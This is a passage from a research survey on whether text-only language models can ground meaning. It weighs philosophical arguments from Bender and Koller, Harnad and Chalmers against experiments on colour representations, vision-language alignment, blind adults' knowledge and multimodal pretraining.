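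Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that text captures everything. Their octopus lacks the parts of a coconut's conceptual role that concern its appearance. They think this makes its concept poorer but not empty, just as people had a poorer concept of water before they learned that it was H₂O. They also accept that models trained on several modalities match human judgements better than models trained on text alone. They therefore treat the lack of perception as a question of degree rather than an absolute barrier, which is much easier to test, but they concede that perception could help. Researchers have directly measured whether text conveys more about appearance than one might expect.

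In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that meaning involves a link between words and things, but reject the idea that training text is only form. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, but when he repeats the sentence in a text message, he still says something false about Peano. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man.

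The same holds for trees. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that person says it. A language model's training text has the same history. If the model counts as a member of the community, its words refer as Luke's do, even if it has never perceived anything. Mandelkern and Linzen think it is an open question whether the model counts, though they find the obvious reasons for excluding models unconvincing. They ask only whether the model's words refer, while Bender and Koller required communicative intent.

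Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only thing Luke can tell anyone about him is wrong. A system's words could likewise refer to things while its answers were terrible. Inherited reference therefore removes an objection to saying that models' words mean something, but it is not evidence that the models are competent.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "grounding" itself, which researchers use in at least five ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate them:

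- Referential grounding connects a representation with a thing in the world, such as "Paris" with the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word with sensory or motor representations, such as "football" with the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick.
- Relational grounding connects a word with other words, as "bachelor" connects with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
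- Epistemic grounding connects words with stored information, such as a medical database.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to, answers the original problem, and that Harnad's sensorimotor solution doesn't supply it. Attaching the word "dog" to an image of a dog connects one internal representation with another, but doesn't explain what connects the image with dogs. The paper concludes that extra modalities and a body are each neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Some text-only models may already have the right causal history, especially after training on people's ratings of their answers. If so, developers who add an image encoder need a reason other than giving the model's words meaning.

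Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers the broader argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires them. He disputes the claim that thought requires senses by describing a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. It might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Since such a being seems conceivable, Chalmers holds that it is possible unless someone finds a specific reason why not.

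Chalmers considers the likely reasons for thinking that thought requires perception or embodiment. One is that all concepts are partly sensory. Others are that all thought depends on relations to the environment, tool use, the body or movement. In each case he finds the claim plausible for some thought but poorly supported for all thought, which is what the argument requires. Someone who has never seen colour may well lack part of the concept "red", but it is hard to say what part of the concept "two" they would lack. Chalmers grants that a pure thinker, one without senses, would be significantly limited in what it could think, and he doesn't claim that language models think. His argument is compatible with a text-only system that is excellent at mathematics but poor on sensory subjects such as sunsets.

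Researchers still disagree about this question. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that Harnad's objection still holds because text is as ungrounded as any other symbols. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats conceptual role and inherited reference as viable replies. It also presents Ellie Pavlick's proposal that researchers should study models' internal representations to see whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone.

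### The catapult and the bear as predictions

A model could lack meaning in the philosopher's sense and still outperform people. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the octopus story, the castaways may never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them, yet its messages still seem meaningless. An argument based on this intuition may be right about meaning, but it gives no reason to expect a text-only model to do worse at prediction, at using language or at expert work done through text.

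Harnad's version does predict a failure, but outside text. *Language Writ Large* distinguishes T2, a Turing test of verbal ability alone, from T3, which also requires the system to match what people can do with their senses and bodies. A text-only model fails T3 for the same reason the octopus can't pick out a coconut. That failure matters on the intrinsic view, but on the means view it matters only if it also makes the model's writing worse.

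Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". As their story illustrates, the system should manage small talk and routine requests, but give useless answers when someone describes a new physical arrangement and asks what to do. More text shouldn't help, they argue, because people constantly have new things to say, and a system without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

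That reasoning assumes that memorising is the only alternative to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill describe another, in which a system combines the relations between concepts in new ways. Text relates rope to tension, knots and fraying, and a model that learned those relations well might make sensible suggestions about a catapult nobody has built.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2. One of its answers began, "Take one stick and punch the bear", and continued with advice to run to the store. Another was to place the sticks over one's head. They also gave it "Three plus five equals" to complete. Four of the five completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a story. They argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

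This last prediction was wrong. In 2022 Piantadosi and Hill listed complex quantitative problems among those that large language models had solved. The catapult prediction hasn't held up well either. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that models often gave plausible replies to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult, and took this as a challenge to Bender and Koller's claim. GPT-2's bad advice now looks more like a result of the model's small size than evidence of a barrier.

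Bender and Koller could defend their argument by saying that modern models don't learn from pure form. They accept that unit tests give a learner partial grounding, and that data that explicitly label the relation between two texts go beyond form. Web text contains worked sums, program outputs and pages in two languages, and developers train chatbots further on people's ratings. But if all this counts as grounding, their argument no longer applies to the models people build and can't show that those models need images.

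They face a similar choice over translation. In 2020 they discussed systems that learn to translate from separate texts in each language, with no paired examples. They wrote that if such a system became as accurate as one trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a clean test, since its web data could easily include paired translations. Still, anyone who denies that it understands language has to accept that a system can beat professional translators without understanding. The argument that meaning is necessary therefore supports very few predictions about command of language.

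Expert performance is a better place to look for failures, but a plausible reply isn't necessarily a good one. The bear is a poor test because people have written a great deal about what to do when they meet one, so a model could repeat the advice without working anything out. The catapult in Bender and Koller's version is a better test because A had just invented it. If she wrote that the coconut keeps rolling out of the cup before the arm is halfway up, someone would have to build what the model suggests to find out whether it works.

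A fair test of Bender and Koller's argument would use many newly invented devices and compare a text-only model with skilled people given the same written descriptions. It would also include a similar model trained on images, and repeat the comparison with increasing amounts of training text. The argument would gain support if the text-only model fell behind mainly on unfamiliar physical arrangements, and if images or interaction closed the gap but more text did not. If more text closed the gap, the earlier mistakes would have come from too little training text.

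## What text records about the perceived world

Training on more text will fix a model's mistakes about catapults only if that text contains the missing facts. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the perceived world gets into text.

### Resolution

Many different states of the world could have produced the same piece of text, and Gao's resolution measures how far a body of data narrows them down. Suppose there were only 16 kinds of evening, all equally likely, which differed in whether the sunset was red or yellow, the sky cloudy or clear, the air dusty or clean, and the weather warm or cold. The sentence "The sunset was red" rules out eight. A weather log that records a clear sky leaves four, and a farmer's complaint about dust leaves two. Each text halves the possibilities and so provides one bit of evidence, which makes three of the four bits needed to identify the evening. Rereading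 the texts won't reveal the temperature, but a diary entry about going back for a coat might, even if the writer never mentions the cold.

Gao similarly defines resolution as the amount of Bayesian evidence about the universe that a dataset provides to a learner who starts from a universal prior. This prior gives some probability to every computable possibility and favours simpler ones.

He then considers what a model might learn in order to predict Wikipedia articles. It could learn only which words tend to appear together. Or it could represent sunsets, geese and cups of coffee as things with properties, along with the people who observe them and write about them. In principle, it could even simulate every particle on Earth. All three models could produce identical articles, and the word-pattern model would need the least computation.

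When tweets are added to a dataset of encyclopedia articles, a word-pattern model has to learn them almost from scratch, because the two share little besides grammar. A world model, which represents people and things, can reuse most of what it has. Suppose the word-pattern model needs 20 units of learning for each kind of data, while the world model needs 100 units to build and 5 more for each kind. The word-pattern model needs less learning in total for up to six kinds of data, and the world model needs less from the seventh onwards.

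Gao gives the example of a coin toss. A random number generator is enough to reproduce a list of heads and tails, so simulating the physics would be a waste. But it might be easier to reproduce a high-definition video of the coin in the air by simulating the coin and working out what the camera would record.

Gao presents all this as intuition and says there is little experimental evidence for or against it. The argument holds only if training finds the more efficient solution, which it might not. He also notes that physical events reach text only through people, who lose much of the detail. A model could therefore predict most sentences about dusty sunsets by learning what people believe about dust, without learning how dust scatters light. Gao suggests raising resolution with images and video, but also with text in many languages and automatically generated proofs, so on his account images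 are a convenient source of evidence about the world but not the only one.

### Recovering colours from distances

A learner that has never seen colours might still work out from text which ones are alike, because people use "red" and "orange" in similar sentences. Suppose it concludes that orange is 1 unit from both red and yellow, and that red and yellow are 2 units apart. The three colours must then lie on a line with orange in the middle. But the learner can't tell which way the line runs, because positions 0, 1 and 2 for red, orange and yellow fit the distances just as well as positions 2, 1 and 0.

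A learner that knows from text how far apart colours are needs only a few labelled examples to match colour words to real hues. For example, text might indicate that orange is one step from red and one step from yellow. If someone shows the learner a red at position 0 on a scale of real hues, orange could be at 1 or −1. If they also show it a yellow at position 2, orange must be at 1, and the learner can pick out orange without a labelled example of it. Perceived colour has three dimensions, so a full map would need four examples that don't all lie in one plane, which is still very few compared with the number of colour words.

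Uneven distances can make labels unnecessary. If red and orange were 1 unit apart and orange and yellow were 3, a learner with three unlabelled colour samples could match them to the words in only one way.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried the labelled version on text-only models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. For instance, they gave a model a few examples of "left" on a small grid written out as text, then tested it on "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest learned the words it had examples for and answered correctly for several others. Patel and Pavlick suggested that developers might therefore be able to ground a text-only model with very little data. But the grids were text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could recognise anything through a camera.

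Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether text supplies the distances. They took the 18 most common names from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. They found each name's average position in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. Then they extracted vectors for the same names from three early text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

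One test compared the two sets of similarities using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. When the colour words appeared in sentences, BERT and ELECTRA scored between 0.23 and 0.26 at their best layers. A tau of 0.25 means the rankings agree on about five comparisons in eight, when chance would give four. So the models' colour layout resembled the human one only loosely.

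In the other test, the researchers fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB coordinates and tried it on held-out chips. It explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours. This looks much better than the earlier result, but most of those chips had the same names as chips used in the fitting, so the map seldom had to place an unfamiliar colour word.

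Much simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, which stores one fixed vector per word, scored 0.23 on the first test and 72 points on the second. Counts of neighbouring words scored up to 0.17 and 72 points. A rough layout of the colours therefore seems easy to get from text. Better models may well improve on it, since larger versions of BERT came closer to human perception than smaller ones.

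### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Colour might be one case of something much more general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are likewise partial records of one world, so a large enough model should be able to work out the world's structure from either. If the hypothesis is right, images could save a language model a lot of data without being necessary. Huh and colleagues likewise conclude that the main advantage of paired images and text might be efficiency.

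Their mathematical argument concerns how often things occur together. For two observations a and b, they use pointwise mutual information:

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together in time, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If red skies and dust each appear in 10 per cent of observations, they should coincide in 1 per cent by chance. If they actually coincide in 4 per cent, the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 4, and K, its base-2 logarithm, is 2. Certain training methods represent observations as vectors whose dot products match K, apart from a constant. Suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. Pictures and sentences then co-occur at the same rates, so K is the same for both, and a learner trained on pictures ends up with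 the same geometry as one trained on sentences. Huh and colleagues tried this with colours, and co-occurrence in small photographs and in text both gave roughly the layout that people perceive.

Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information pictures and text share would limit how closely vision and language models can agree, but leave open whether that limit matters in practice.

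To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They used a vision model to find the ten pictures most similar to each picture, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the average fraction of items the two lists share. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 items. The researchers didn't claim to know whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

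Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the small collection made agreement too easy. If it contains only a few cars, both models will pick them as neighbours of any other car because nothing is closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model can pick cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks captions that name the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs from the same modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection can't explain the fall by itself. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the researchers compared each item's nearest 1% of the collection instead of its nearest ten items. Text and image models therefore seem to agree about broad categories but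 disagree about how to arrange items within them.

Short captions explain only part of the disagreement between text and image models. When Koepke and colleagues used Gemini to write longer captions, agreement rose until the captions reached about 100 to 250 words, then stopped rising. On a measure that compares the full ranking of similarities, text and image models agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as much as two vision models did.

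They also tested 55 language models and found that the link between agreement and scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning levelled off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced some of this to Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.66 with careful human descriptions of photographs and 0.46 with Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 when they shortened the human descriptions to a tenth of their length.

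That restores the evidence for the trend, but not for the stronger claim of convergence. Herbst and colleagues also used samples of 1,024 pairs, which are too sparse to test fine detail. Even on these samples, scores between text and vision models were little more than 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same modality. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable. It matched images with several captions and captions with several images, and reported that the structure shared by the models reflected subtle distinctions that people also make.

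Some of the mismatch comes from things that pictures leave out. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, collected images for 746 concepts and tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models put the right answer among their top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, and vision models less than 45 per cent. A photograph of France doesn't show which city is its capital, so this gap is no reason to give a language model pictures. But Gideoni and colleagues also found that captions leave things out. Two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions (a similarity of 0.97), but a vision model gave the photographs themselves a similarity of −0.06, so the captions omitted nearly everything that made the pictures different.

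The training method also affects how closely text models agree with vision models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, when their training examples pair up the same states of the world. The proof covers methods that predict one view of something from another, rather than the next token. A 109-million-parameter text encoder trained this way agreed with vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. Ordinary language models' low agreement with vision models may therefore reflect next-token prediction as much as what text contains.

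All these scores measure how models arrange information, not how much they have. A language model could represent that a Volvo faces the camera and still place its caption closest to captions of other Volvos. Finding out what a text-only model has learned about appearances requires testing it on tasks.

### Visual skills learned from text

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on different kinds of text, then connected each one to a vision encoder and gave them all the same further training on images. They tested the models on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Because the image training was the same for every model, differences in scores had to come from the text. Most experiments used models with 3 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of text.

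Han and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a single kind of text, such as law, literature, food or computer code. The models that did best on questions about counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles had been trained either on text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text full of description, such as writing about food and the arts. When the researchers varied the proportions of the two, adding reasoning text improved scores until it made up about 75 per cent of the total, while adding descriptions of the visual world helped only at first.

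The best mixture had about 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description. With reasoning text fixed at 60 per cent, increasing the share of description from 5 to 15 per cent raised the average score from 31.9 to 32.7, but increasing it to 30 per cent lowered the score to 31.6. These differences are small and come from a single random seed, so the exact proportions are uncertain. A larger trial supported the general approach. Two models with 7 billion parameters were each trained on a trillion tokens, and the one given more reasoning text scored 38.6 on the picture questions, against 37.3 for the other. It also predicted text better.

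Code doesn't describe what anything looks like, so its benefit must come mainly from reasoning skills that carry over to pictures. Han and colleagues distinguish these skills from perception, which depended more on the vision encoder and the image training. When they removed perception exercises from the image training, scores fell most on general questions about pictures and on reading text and charts. Removing the reasoning exercises did less harm. Even the reasoning was weak in these small models. When asked to explain its answers, a model trained entirely on code gave explanations more than six times as long as those from a model trained without code, but a language model judged only 9.5 per cent of them sound, compared with 4.5 per cent for the model trained without code.

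Training on text did improve perception, though the gain didn't come from any specialised kind of text. In a test with 1,861 images, the model trained on ordinary web pages was the best at identifying which objects were present, and its lead was greatest for small and medium-sized objects. Han and colleagues suggest that varied writing mentions many minor details of a scene. The models tested gained vision late, so these results may not apply to natively multimodal ones.

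Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to testing what text conveys about appearances. The researchers had language models write programs that drew objects and scenes, then trained vision models on the drawings alone. The vision models learned features that also worked on real photographs. Any visual information in the drawings had come from text, including code.

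### Smell, touch and movement

Sight is probably the sense that text covers best, since people describe what they see in such detail. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of experience by comparing models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two large collections, the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. The ratings cover abstract properties, such as how emotional a word is, and how strongly people experience what it refers to through each sense and each part of the body.

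The researchers also compared patterns across many ratings at once, because a single rating can mislead. Pasta and roses might get similar ratings for smell, although pasta looks and tastes much more like noodles. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, the models came closest to people on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, did less well on sensory properties, and did worst on those related to movement.

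GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also trained on images, were significantly closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained on language alone. This fits the idea that images supply something text lacks. But GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer and generally stronger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images.

A difference in ratings also doesn't always matter for writing. A model could give an odd rating for how much the word "rose" involves the hands and still write well about pruning, because gardeners have published so much advice on it. Such errors would matter more for expert advice on skills that people learn by feel and seldom explain, such as judging when a rusted bolt is about to shear.

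### What people blind from birth know

People who are blind from birth learn language without ever seeing. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults to rank animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

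Blind people's answers suggested that they had inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For instance, they tended to think of bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. If they had learned about appearances by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words.

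Bedny's group then looked at colour more closely in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Evidently, conversation had taught the blind participants more about why things have certain colours than about which colours they have.

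Blind people make mistakes about the colours of particular things but can reason successfully about colour. A text-only model could easily do the opposite. People chatting about bananas have little reason to mention that they are yellow, but a model trained on trillions of tokens will have met the fact many times in children's books, encyclopedias and recipes. Blind people's mistakes therefore don't show that text lacks such facts. Their success at reasoning about colour is better evidence for the text-only case, because they managed it with far less language than a model gets.

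People who gain sight later in life offer some support for the idea that a few examples can connect existing knowledge to a new sense. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Huh and colleagues cite a study by Held and colleagues (2011) in which children blind from birth quickly learned to do this after gaining sight. However, the children already knew shapes by touch, and matching one sense to another is easier to imagine than matching a sense to words alone.

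Blind people have hearing, touch, smell and bodies, and they learned to speak among people who could point things out and hand them over. Their knowledge of animals' size and shape may have come from touch rather than language, since many will have stroked a dog or held a toy elephant. Blind lawyers, translators and novelists therefore show that people can reach a professional command of language without sight, but not that they could do so without any senses. There is no comparable group for testing whether language requires a body, because everyone who has learned a language has had one.

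## What happens to language when images and video are added to pretraining

Researchers can control what a language model learns from in ways they can't with a person. They train one version on text alone and another on the same text plus images or video, then test both on text. The differences so far have been small, and working out what caused them takes some care.

### Transfer, competition and a fair comparison

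Adding images and video to pretraining can improve a model's language ability or harm it. It can help through cross-modal transfer, in which training on one modality improves performance on another. For example, a model that learns from photographs how dust changes a sunset might get better at predicting sentences about sunsets. It can harm language ability through capacity competition, in which modalities compete for a model's limited number of parameters. If the model uses some of them to represent the texture of clouds, it has fewer left for Icelandic verb endings.

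*Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when transfer should be possible. It treats reality as a list of unknown numbers, some of which affect both modalities and some only one. Each sentence or picture is a noisy measurement of a weighted sum of these numbers. Suppose two of the shared numbers are a and b, and every sentence measures a + b. A million sentences would determine the sum very precisely, but the learner still couldn't tell how much of it was a. One picture that measured a by itself would help the learner separate the two more than another million sentences would.

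The general result uses Fisher information, which measures how tightly data pin down an unknown quantity. For the shared numbers, it simply adds up:

I(text and pictures) = I(text) + I(pictures)

Even pictures without captions therefore add information about anything shared that they measure. But the formula assumes a learner that makes perfect use of its data. It leaves out limited parameters and training difficulties, so it can't show whether competition would outweigh the benefit. Gupta and colleagues present their result as proof that pictures can help in some conditions, but not as a guarantee that they will. Their reported gains are for image and audio models, so they don't establish the effect on text.

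To test fairly how adding images and video to pretraining affects language ability, researchers have to train a multimodal model and a text-only model on the same amount of ordinary text. Ideally, the text-only model also gets the captions, without the pictures. The evaluation should contain no pictures. Researchers should also train each version several times, because scores vary slightly with the random numbers, or seeds, that a run starts from. Large experiments seldom do this because every repeat costs as much as the original.

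### Child-sized experiments

Experiments from 2021 to 2023 mostly found that images didn't improve performance on text. In 2021 Yun, Sun and Pavlick compared two vision-and-language models with text-only counterparts and found that the multimodal models didn't represent word meanings significantly better. The main exceptions involved visual words. In *Is BERT Blind?* (2023), Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor found that text encoders trained with images were better than text-only ones at tasks such as matching objects to their usual colours, but worse at ordinary language tasks. *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, by Gan, Zhao and colleagues, reports that adding images so often failed to help, or did harm, that developers commonly froze the language model's parameters while attaching vision to it.

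Images might matter more to a learner with very little text, because the text alone would teach it less. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024) tested this by training models on datasets of various sizes, with and without images, and measuring how well they learned words. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only with the smallest datasets. Even then, the benefit sometimes disappeared when the models could also learn from the words around each word.

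In BabyLM, a yearly competition, researchers train models on about as much language as a child receives. In the 2023 round, Amariucai and Warstadt varied the amounts of text and images independently. They suspected that the simple wording of captions had made earlier models worse at language, so they used more varied text from Wikipedia. Adding images didn't harm their models' language ability, but it didn't consistently improve it either. They had the resources for only a few runs, so they might have missed a small benefit.

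Klerings, Bartelt and Mueller (2024), in *Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Language Models Are Highly Modular*, ran a cleaner comparison for the next round. Half of their training text was mostly transcribed speech and language addressed to children, and the other half was image captions. Their text-only models got exactly the same captions, but with the image input switched off. They trained three models of each kind from different seeds. When they gave the two halves of the text equal weight, the average scores were:

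| Test | With images | Same text without images |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (which of two sentences is grammatical) | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| BLiMP supplement | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| EWoK (which of two continuations makes sense) | 51.9% | 51.9% |

BLiMP scores varied by about two points between seeds (standard deviations of 2.0 with images and 1.5 without), so the gap between the two kinds of model on that test means little. With only one seed each, the researchers could easily have concluded that images damage grammar. EWoK is the most relevant of the three tests because it requires knowledge of the world, but guessing scores 50 per cent, and neither kind of model had learned enough for the test to reveal a benefit from images.

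Klerings and colleagues also identified the 100 neurons in their models that contributed most to each task. The models relied on different neurons when a question came with a picture than when the same question came without one. One reason transfer might fail, then, is that a model processes captioned pictures and plain text with largely separate neurons, so what it learns from the pictures may never affect its answers about text. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

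Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said nearby. In a test of 22 words, the model chose the matching picture out of four about 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent.

The model never interacted with anyone, which counts a little against Bender and Koller's suggestion that a learner needs interaction as well as pictures and sound. But much of the speech was addressed to the child, so the recordings still reflected other people's efforts to teach him. The test requires pictures, so it can't be given to a text-only model. The result shows that a learner can connect some common words with things from very little experience, but not that this improves its use of language.

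### Half a trillion tokens of text, with and without video

A benefit that fades as text increases should be hard to find in a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for a benefit at that scale in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text with models trained on the same amount of text plus another 520 billion tokens of video, images or both. The standard model had 2.3 billion parameters and used 1.5 billion of them for each token.

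These models learned to generate images as well as take them as input. During training, the program added random noise to the vectors for an image or video frame, and the model had to predict how to remove it. The total loss was the text loss plus three times the error on this task. So even silent video could change the model's parameters directly, which it can't do when the loss covers only text.

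Tong and colleagues measured perplexity on two collections of held-out text. One came from the same web collection as the training text, and the other was a set of notes that differed from it more. They tried three additions:

- Video without any text, sampled at one frame per second, slightly improved perplexity on the web text compared with the text-only model. On the notes it made perplexity slightly worse.
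- Captioned images from the web gave the worst perplexity of the three on both collections.
- A mixture of video, captioned images and videos paired with descriptions of actions made perplexity slightly worse on both.

The result for the notes matters at least as much as the result for video, which is the one usually quoted in favour of pictures. An expert has to deal with unfamiliar material, and every addition made the model slightly worse at that. The researchers expect this gap to narrow with more training.

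One explanation for the harm from captioned images is that the wording of the captions causes it and the pictures contribute little. Captions are short and repetitive, so a model that learns to predict them may get slightly worse at predicting essays or forum posts. Video consists only of pictures, so it should also have harmed language if pictures were the cause, but it did not.

To test the idea, Tong and colleagues used a separate language model to turn samples of text into vectors, then measured how far the average caption lay from the average web page. The distance was 0.196 for ordinary web captions, 0.215 for captions from the stock photography company Shutterstock, and 0.286 for captions rewritten by an AI model. The sources with more distant captions also worsened perplexity more, especially on the notes. That fits the explanation, but three sources are too few to establish it, and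 they differ in their pictures as well as their captions. Training a model on the captions alone, as Klerings and colleagues did at a much smaller scale, would separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures.

A second experiment trained models on different combinations of web text and Shutterstock images, with zero to 100 billion tokens of each. Adding images to a fixed amount of text again slightly improved perplexity on web text and slightly worsened it on the notes. No repeat seeds were reported, but finding the same pattern at several data sizes makes the result a little more reliable. Adding text helped image generation much more than adding images helped language modeling. Models trained on more text consistently generated images that matched their descriptions better, probably because they understood the descriptions better.

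### How much competition depends on the design

Some of the apparent competition between text and images comes from the model's architecture. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which lets a token use information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. When Tong and colleagues replaced a shared feed-forward network with one for text and another for images, text perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, a large change compared with the effects of adding images. But the second network also gave the model more parameters in total, although it used no more of them for each token, so the extra parameters may explain some of the improvement.

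A mixture-of-experts model goes further by splitting the feed-forward network into many small ones, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them and can learn how to divide the experts between modalities. In one such model with 13.5 billion parameters, most experts specialised in text. Experts that specialised in images or handled both were more common in the later layers.

Tong and colleagues also compared multimodal and text-only models at a fixed computing budget of 10^21 operations. With the ordinary design, the multimodal model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text and the text-only model 13.6 (lower is better). With a mixture-of-experts design, the multimodal model had 12.3 and the text-only model 12.0. Which model did better depended on the architecture, so neither result is strong evidence about the effect of images in general. The researchers conclude that competition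 is "largely solvable", which seems fair for models of this size. However, there is much less evidence that images help than that they do little harm.

### Blank pictures

The slight improvement from video might mean that a model learns something from moving images that helps it predict text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, another study from Meta, gives a strong reason for doubt. One of its experiments trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of pictures, mostly without captions, and varied how complicated the pictures were. Compared with a model trained on the text alone, perplexity changed as follows, with negative numbers meaning an improvement:

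| Pictures added | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain colour backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Images filled with a single colour or random noise improved the model's predictions most, and photographs came last. A single-colour image amounts to three numbers, for its red, green and blue. It has no objects, shapes or shadows, so a model couldn't use it to learn that the sun reddens as it sets. A model could learn even less from random noise. If visual knowledge were improving the predictions, photographs should have helped most.

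The improvement must therefore come from some effect on the training process. When a model received the pictures but training ignored its errors on them, its results closely matched those of the text-only model. So the benefit came from learning the picture task, even though the task was easy, and not from the extra vectors in the input.

The benefit also depended on which parts of the model the two modalities shared:

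- With separate feed-forward networks but shared attention and normalisation (a step that keeps a layer's numbers within a steady range), blank pictures improved perplexity by 0.211.
- With separate attention as well, the improvement fell to 0.045.
- With all three separate, the result was nearly the same as training on text alone.
- With all three shared, perplexity got worse by 0.272. Even blank pictures can compete with text if they have to use the same feed-forward network.

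*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* proposes that shared attention lets each modality provide context for the other, but a blank picture has no useful context to provide. It seems more likely that an easy second task acts as a regulariser, which keeps parameters from fitting the training text too narrowly. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but it does rule out the possibility that the vision encoder passed on something it had learned from captions, because a version that took raw pixels without an encoder improved even more (0.266).

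A text-only control isn't enough to show that images improve a model's language, because a model trained with images can outperform it for reasons unrelated to what the images show. Researchers also need a control with blank or scrambled images, handled in the same way as the real ones. Tong and colleagues found a slight gain from video but didn't use such a control, so blank frames might have produced the same gain or a larger one.

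### The disagreement over video

Video slightly improved perplexity on web text in one study and slightly worsened it in the other. The simplest explanation is chance, because *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used a single seed for every experiment, and a change of 0.052 could easily fall within the normal variation between runs. The differences between photographs and blank pictures are several times larger and follow a clearer pattern, but they would also be more convincing if the experiments were repeated.

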